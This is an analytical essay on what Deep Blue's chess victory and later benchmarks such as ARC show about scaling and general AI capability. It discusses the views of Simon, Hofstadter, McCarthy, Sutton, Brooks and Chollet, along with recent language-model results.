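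### Simon's defence of Deep Blue

Unlike most critics of the old argument, Simon continued to think that Deep Blue's success was important for understanding intelligence. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, he and Newell had proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and changes structures made of symbols, has everything necessary for general intelligent action. By general intelligent action they meant behaviour as broad as a human's, suited to the system's goals and surroundings "in any real situation".

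They also argued that intelligence consists largely in using knowledge to limit search to a few possibilities. By this measure, Deep Blue did badly compared with Kasparov. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that Deep Blue searched 18 billion positions in three minutes. They thought that human players almost never considered more than 1,000 branches.

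Simon and Munakata credited Deep Blue's improvement between 1996 and 1997 mainly to better chess knowledge. Its speed had doubled, but each extra ply multiplies the work by four or five, so it could search only about half a ply deeper. Yet grandmasters noticed a marked change in how it played, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata's arithmetic is sound, but the two matches were too short to measure the improvement, and the grandmasters' impressions are weak evidence of its cause.

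Simon also emphasized that Deep Blue could dismiss useless moves. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review after the 1996 match, reports his view that such selectivity makes a computer's work a form of thinking. He admitted he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people, but said Deep Blue combined brute force and selectivity in different proportions from a human player. This blurs an important difference between a master, who ignores a move because it looks pointless, and Deep Blue, which mostly skipped moves that alpha-beta had proved irrelevant.

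Even if Simon was right about both knowledge and selectivity, that would make Deep Blue more like a human chess player than its critics thought, but no better at anything else. Simon and Munakata wrote that Deep Blue had an exceptional amount of knowledge for such a small subject. They also placed grandmaster chess near the top of the middle level on a three-level scale of difficulty, below many everyday tasks, although Simon and his colleagues had placed chess at the core of human intellect in 1958.

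### Whether Deep Blue was thinking

"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times in 1996. He had come to believe that a machine could play chess well without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. According to a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he saw little point in such a victory because Deep Blue's play explained nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

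The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison for the opposite purpose. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether "thinking" describes a result or a way of reaching it.

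McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent but thought it fell short because it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the common complaint that its search was blind. He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron doesn't understand chess either. When people told him that grandmasters do not search 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since most of what happens in the brain is unconscious.

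Daniel Dennett made a similar reply in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain was also a massively parallel search engine, with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising moves. He argued that saying Kasparov used intuition only means that he couldn't explain how he found his good moves. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but Kasparov also relied on generations of players, coaches and books.

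The memory experiments are evidence that Kasparov and Deep Blue used very different methods. Masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board when the pieces are on random squares, whereas Deep Blue could generate and search moves from such a position as usual. Dennett is right that introspection cannot show what the brain does, but he goes too far when he says there is no evidence that the methods were very different. He also admits that the two search trees must have had very different shapes.

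Dennett's argument also leaves open whether success at chess implies success elsewhere. Even if Kasparov's brain chose chess moves exactly as Deep Blue did, Kasparov could also do many other things. Dennett touches on this when he says that only the decisions to offer or accept a draw, or to resign, connect the closed world of chess with the real one, where players get tired and have other things to do. Deep Blue's operators made those decisions for it.

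The Berkeley philosopher John Searle told the New York Times that Deep Blue's achievement mattered no more than a pocket calculator's, because human intelligence requires consciousness. He may be right about consciousness, but a machine without it could still be competent at many different kinds of tasks, so his objection does not address general capability.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy thought the problem was what researchers had chosen to work on. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study this fruit fly because it is cheap and breeds quickly, not because they care about the flies themselves. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent decades breeding the flies for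 racing. They would have produced some science, McCarthy wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy listed three human methods that chess programs had dropped or never acquired:

- People examine only promising moves.
- They can recognize that a move resembles one they have already rejected, and reject it for the same reason. An early Soviet program did this too, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
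- They divide the board into regions, study each separately, and then consider how the regions affect one another.

He illustrated the third with an imaginary game of chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they could divide the board into parts, whereas a program would treat it as a single position. If there were four times as many legal moves, 140 instead of 35, a computer that could search 12 plies on a normal board would reach fewer than nine, and would have to spread those moves across the whole board.

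This helps explain why Deep Blue's success did not extend to other problems. McCarthy thought programs would need these methods for harder problems, so researchers who found ways to win without them had learned less about those problems. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, because he believed champion-level play was possible with far less computing. He was right, since later programs would have matched Kasparov on a home computer of the mid-1990s. But those programs still played only chess, so using less computing did not make them general.

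### Do critics keep moving the standard?

Supporters of artificial intelligence often complain that critics choose a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Hofstadter seems to be a good example. According to the New York Times, in 1979 he regarded chess as a creative pursuit like composing music. In 1996 he said it was less lofty than music and literature, which he said require a soul. In the same article, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that did not lead to an audit. *Blues for Deep Blue*, from The Wilson Quarterly, reports that another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, proposed writing fiction. *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (AAAI, 1997), the collection from a workshop on the match, included a paper titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

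It is reasonable to change a test that doesn't measure what people thought it did. If pupils can pass a reading exam by memorizing the answers, the school should write a new exam, even though the pupils met every requirement of the old one. People expected chess to reveal general powers of thought that were hard to examine directly. Once they could examine Deep Blue and see that it lacked those powers, they had good reason to stop using chess as the test.

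The complaint is unfair to critics who objected before the success. Eight years before Deep Blue won, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business. The complaint can also rest on doubtful accounts of what critics said. The Wilson Quarterly says Dreyfus claimed in 1992 that formidable chess computers would always be science fiction, but Dreyfus maintained that he had never thought championship chess impossible in principle for a computer.

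The complaint is stronger against people who drop a test without reconsidering the intuition behind it. Hofstadter had wrongly felt that chess required general intelligence, and that mistake gave him a reason to doubt the same feeling about music. He did come to doubt it, and years later he listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had shaken his belief that computers would take hundreds of years to approach the human mind.

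Gelernter accepted that computers might one day be better than people at nearly everything, but he still denied that they would have minds. He never based this view on performance, so he did not change his standard. But this also means that no test can refute his view, and that chess is not evidence for or against it.

### General-purpose models that play chess badly

Researchers can use language models to test the reverse claim, that a system with broad abilities will also play chess well. These models are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, and a single model can write programs, translate and answer questions in many subjects. A language model has no built-in list of legal moves, so it has to work out from text where the pieces are and which moves are legal.

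In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for machine learning competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models could not use chess programs, and a model that failed to give a legal move after three retries lost the game. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way, each within eight moves. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the games and estimated by eye that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200 and Grok 4 at about 800. The chess program Mac Hack achieved a rating of roughly 1,200 in its first tournament in 1967.

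*LLM Chess*, a benchmark that Sai Kolasani, Maxim Saplin and colleagues published later in 2025, tested more than 50 models on a much easier task, playing against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Many of the models could not win consistently or even finish their games.

An older model had scored above o3's estimated rating. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a given text. When he gave it the moves of a game in standard notation, it played at a rating of about 1,750, although about one game in six ended with an illegal move. It was much weaker than o3 at most other tasks. The two ratings come from very different methods, but the gap suggests that training on written chess games may matter more than broad ability. DeepMind's chess network that plays without search is further evidence, since it reached grandmaster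 level on Lichess after training on chess alone.

In February 2026, DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings and played much better than the previous generation. Broad ability and chess skill may therefore tend to rise together in language models, as they do weakly in people. But more chess in the training data would also improve play, and we can't tell from the rankings which caused the improvement.

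The tournament rules excluded another way for a general-purpose model to play well. If the model can write and run software, it can write an alpha-beta program and let that choose the moves. Its chess would then depend on the programmer's general ability, as Deep Blue's did.

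## What a narrow scaling success shows about general capability

With more computing power, chess programs went from beating a beginner to beating the world champion, but they still couldn't do anything else. People have cited this record to argue that scaling leads to general capability, that it doesn't, and that researchers should rely on scaling either way. Chess supports some premises of these arguments much better than others.

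### From one hard task to many

The optimistic inference has four steps:

1. Scaling a method has taken it past human level on a hard task.
2. Doing this task well requires abilities that many other tasks also require.
3. More scaling will keep strengthening those abilities.
4. Enough scaling will therefore produce general capability.

Chess satisfies the first premise but refutes the second, since Deep Blue won without the general abilities that people bring to the game. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that general abilities lead to skill at chess, but that there is no clear path from chess skill to general abilities, because a program can reach the same strength by taking shortcuts.

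The inference from success at a game to general capability returned with programs that learn. OpenAI called Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, "a step towards advanced AI systems" that could handle the complexity of the real world. Five had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and had beaten top players. Chollet reports that once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Five also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, so its skill did not cover all of Dota 2.

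An optimist could offer a better example than a game, such as a network that learns to predict text. Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess, but this network has to handle grammar, arithmetic, law, programming and chess, because people write about all of them. That is some reason to expect its abilities to grow together. This argument is stronger, but its case for general capability no longer rests on one success, and it needs evidence that many tasks do improve together. It also still needs the third premise, which chess gives some reason to doubt too, since Heinz found that the gain from an extra ply halved as one program searched deeper.

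### From chess to today's tests

Sceptics start from the same history:

1. Chess programs improved steadily with computing power, passed the world champion and stayed narrow.
2. Today's AI systems also improve steadily with computing power, and pass people on one test after another.
3. Their success on these tests is therefore no evidence of generality.

Deep Blue is a counterexample to the claim that any system must be general if scaling took it past human champions, but it does not establish that scaled systems always stay narrow. That conclusion would require today's systems to improve on one task at a time, as chess programs did, and this premise is weak. A faster chess chip improved only chess, while a new language model usually improves on its predecessor at programming, mathematics and translation together, with a single network.

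High scores on fifty tests might result from fifty separate preparations, because developers know most tests in advance and can prepare a model for each one. Chollet raised this objection to large collections of tests in 2019. A system may handle a situation it has never met only because its developers had met it and built in the answer. He therefore looks for what he calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

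In *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on a contest built around Chollet's own test of this ability, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) applied the objection to language models. They argued that between 2020 and early 2024 bigger models had gained skill at particular tasks while their generality was "roughly static". When researchers gave the models the public test puzzles directly, OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none and GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 9 per cent. That is slow progress, but on only one family of puzzles, and the score also depended on how people used the model. Ryan Greenblatt reached 42 per cent with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, testing them on the puzzle's examples and repairing the most promising ones. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a post about this method, reports that more computation per puzzle would have raised the score.

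A test result is evidence of breadth whenever a broad system is more likely than a narrow one to produce it, so even a test that developers prepared for can provide some evidence. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is broadly competent. If the model passes a famous test that a broad system would pass 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one built for the test 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 11 per cent. If it instead passes ten different kinds of task that its developers had never seen, and a broad system would pass all ten half the time and a narrow one 1 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 85 per cent. Deep Blue's victory was like passing the famous test, because Hsu had been working towards it for twelve years.

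### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a different conclusion from the chess record. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods that use computation have turned out to be the most effective "by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, available computing power seems fixed, so researchers improve their results by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the built-in knowledge makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computation, so progress levels off. Then far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the complicated one. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

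In chess, the best evidence for his argument comes from the years before Deep Blue, when the teams behind Chess and Hitech set aside selective methods and built programs that searched every move. AlphaZero's later victory over Stockfish is also consistent with his argument.

Sutton's account of Deep Blue's 1997 win is less accurate. He describes it as a defeat for researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess, but full-width search had led the field for about twenty years by then, and Deep Blue owed much of its strength to hand-built chess knowledge, which worked together with its search. Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they usually do in practice.

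The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week or so with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that researchers still rely on human ingenuity but apply it in different places. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. Its designers build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, because a network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation. People also choose the network's size and shape, devise its training and label the training images. Brooks would judge a method by the total resources it uses, including human work and energy, and he points out that a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing while a human brain uses 20.

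Brooks also describes a network that, lacking useful knowledge, read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Sutton had already allowed for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" in modern vision systems, so the two men disagree less about image networks than the titles of their essays suggest. Brooks has the better case on how much credit computation deserves, because counting Deep Blue's positions per second but leaving out the years of chip design and the grandmasters' work gives computation too much. Still, it matters how widely the human design work applies. The design of a convolutional network can serve for thousands of kinds of object, whereas Deep Blue's table of values for rooks on files is useless outside chess.

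In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that general methods using computation keep succeeding, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton's four fields all have an obvious measure of success, such as the result of a game or a correctly transcribed sentence, but a company drafting a sick-leave policy has no comparable measure.

The more important limit for general capability is that every example in Sutton's essay concerns a single task, so "general" describes the methods, not the systems they produced. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) reads the essay as a call to recreate the problem-solver from nothing instead of solving problems directly, and Sutton does end by asking for systems that can discover things as people can. The history of computer chess is good evidence about which methods to scale, but it is no evidence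 that scaling them produces such a system.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In a paper published eight months after Sutton's essay, Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill at a known task in two ways, by building in knowledge or by supplying practice. As an extreme case of practice, he describes a table that stores situations from a video game along with the right action for each. For a new situation, it returns the action for the most similar one stored. The table works like Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions, except that it doesn't need an exact match. With enough entries it could master any game that can generate unlimited examples, but adding entries never makes it better at a different game.

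Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Each task contributes, roughly,

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches after training.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of a working solution that the system still has to find, given what it started with and the simplest program that fits its training examples. It is zero if that program already works in new situations.
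- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Information that a slow learner needs to see again counts again.

Chollet measures the last three quantities on a common scale, the length of computer programs. The information in a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the starting system already contains enough for a program half as long to produce the solution, its priors are 0.5. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the formula is useful for designing tests but not for scoring a real system.

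Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.5 and the other needs 1.1. The first scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the second 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, despite their equal skill. Deep Blue would score close to zero at chess because its designers had built almost the whole solution into it, leaving almost nothing for it to learn.

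Chollet and Sutton disagree about whether researchers should build basic knowledge of the world into general systems. Chollet wants these systems to start with a grasp of objects, numbers, simple geometry and goal-directed behaviour, close to what psychologists think infants have. Sutton lists space, objects and multiple agents among the things that researchers should not build in. Results from chess cannot settle the disagreement, because the knowledge built into chess programs was specific to chess.

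Chollet says he is not offering the one true definition of intelligence, and critics have found gaps in it. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. An expert who has stopped learning is hard to account for under such a definition. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) discusses this problem for its own measure, which divides what a system learns by the energy it uses. A trained system that no longer learns has an efficiency of zero, but it would be odd to conclude that it has no intelligence. Chollet would answer that the intelligence lay in the process that produced the system. For forecasting, whether the system can take on the next task matters more than whether we call it intelligent.

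*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that Chollet's measure covers only artificial tasks that someone has defined beforehand. It proposes counting new skills only while the system keeps itself going, and dividing by the data, energy, development and time required. The requirement that a system keep itself going suits animals better than chess machines. Accounting for resources is relevant to both, because Chollet's formula leaves out computation, although he suggests that others could add it. Under his formula as it stands, a system that tries a billion possibilities can score as well as one that finds the answer at once.

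### Brute force in the ARC contest

In the same paper, Chollet presented a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, that show a pattern before and after some change. The person or program taking the test has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle involves filling in the missing part of a symmetrical design, and another involves removing stray dots. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and the organizers keep 100 puzzles secret so nobody can prepare for them. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

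Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, used only brute-force program search. The winner, known as icecuber, had hand-coded 142 elementary changes to a grid. The program tried them in chains until it found one that turned every "before" grid in the examples into its "after" grid, then applied that chain to the new grid. Without pruning, there are 20,164 chains of two changes, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four. Each extra step multiplies the work by 142, compared with 35 for each ply in chess. The program solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles. No entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scored above 1 per cent.

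Chollet had designed the test to resist brute force, but when the organizers reviewed all the entries from 2020, they found that the entries had between them solved 49 per cent of the secret puzzles, always by some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the test did little to measure general intelligence. In 2024 ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the contest, wrote that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

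That verdict is hard to derive from Chollet's formula. The winning program solved puzzles that neither it nor its author had seen, from about three examples each. Its 142 changes count as priors and lower its score, but its millions of failed attempts don't affect the score. The formula would need a limit on computation to exclude the program. Chollet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they wrote that a score is meaningful only together with a computing budget. They estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85 per cent by generating about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

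The organizers later replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, at the end of 2025 the contest winner scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle, while the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20. The two ran under different conditions, but the elevenfold difference in price shows why scores alone are a poor basis for comparison.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The 2020 results support this, since the program with the best score in the contest can only transform coloured grids.

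### Four questions about a scaling success

Four questions separate a success like Deep Blue's from one that is evidence of something broader.

- What was scaled? Sutton's general methods can be useful elsewhere, while a faster chess chip can't.
- How many unlike tasks improved with it? The optimist needs many and the sceptic assumes one.
- What did people supply for each task? Brooks's hidden ingenuity and Chollet's priors both belong here.
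- What does the next task cost, in human work, data and computation? A broad system should be able to take on a new task cheaply.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | 2020 ARC winner | Current frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was scaled | Chess positions searched per second | Training by self-play, with search | Chains of grid changes tried | General training of one network, and computation per answer |
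| Unlike tasks that improved | None besides chess | Three board games, each with its own trained network | About a fifth of 100 varied puzzles, all with coloured grids | Many, including programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games |
| What people supplied for each task | Chess circuits, about 8,000 features, opening book | Exact rules of the game | Nothing for a single puzzle, but 142 hand-written changes for the format | Sometimes only instructions, sometimes tools, special training or memory software |
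| Cost of the next task | New chips and a new evaluation function | A simulator and hours or days of training on many chips | More search inside the format, a new program outside it | From one request to a new round of training |

AlphaZero shows why the first two questions need separate answers. Its method was general, but in 2019 Chollet knew of no use for it outside board games. By 2024, he and his colleagues could point to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses a neural network to guide a search for mathematical proofs. Researchers had to find a new task that suited such a search and build a system for it, while AlphaZero itself still played only board games.

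The best evidence of breadth in current models comes from tasks that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. This surrounding software is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Since actions measure how much experience a player needed, this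 is evidence of the efficient learning that Chollet's definition requires, and ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in that respect. In another set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote its own planners and search algorithms for individual games, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had to do that work by hand. OpenAI also claims leading results for Astra in software engineering, science, computer use and professional work.

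The 37-point gap between the two harnesses suggests that neither score measures the model alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that Sol did so badly after solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Sol's success in mathematics did not carry over to small games until people changed the software around the model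 to keep its reasoning and condense its history, which tripled its score.

ARC-AGI-3 is also much tidier than most work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics, definite goals and no element of chance, and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Developers can practise on the public games, though the scored ones are different. OpenAI's claims about other fields are self-reported, and leading general-purpose models still played chess like weak amateurs in 2025. Current models nevertheless differ from Deep Blue on the second question, because one network has improved at many different tasks. The answers to the last two questions vary so much from task to task that it is still hard to predict what adding another task would require.

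### What a trend can date

Levy's 1986 chart predicted the date of Deep Blue's victory to within three years because he could measure each year's programs and the level they had to reach on the same rating scale. Nobody could have used the chart to predict when a program would play Go or draft a sick leave policy, because it covered only chess.

Even for a single task, a trend is only reliable while the methods behind it keep improving at a similar rate. The best ARC score rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent at the start of 2024. A straight line through those two points would reach 55.5 per cent around 2031 and the contest's target of 85 per cent around 2040. But new ways of using language models had already raised the score to 55.5 per cent by November 2024.

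A forecast of general capability needs measurements of breadth. One would be the number of dissimilar, previously unseen tasks that a single system can do within a limit on computation. Another would be the human work, data and money needed to add one more task. Both should use tasks that developers did not choose, since otherwise a rising count may only reflect more preparation. If the count rises and the resources needed for each new task fall over several generations of systems, that is evidence of growing breadth, which a forecaster can cautiously extrapolate. Faster improvement on one test cannot replace this evidence, even if the test is as hard as chess once seemed.
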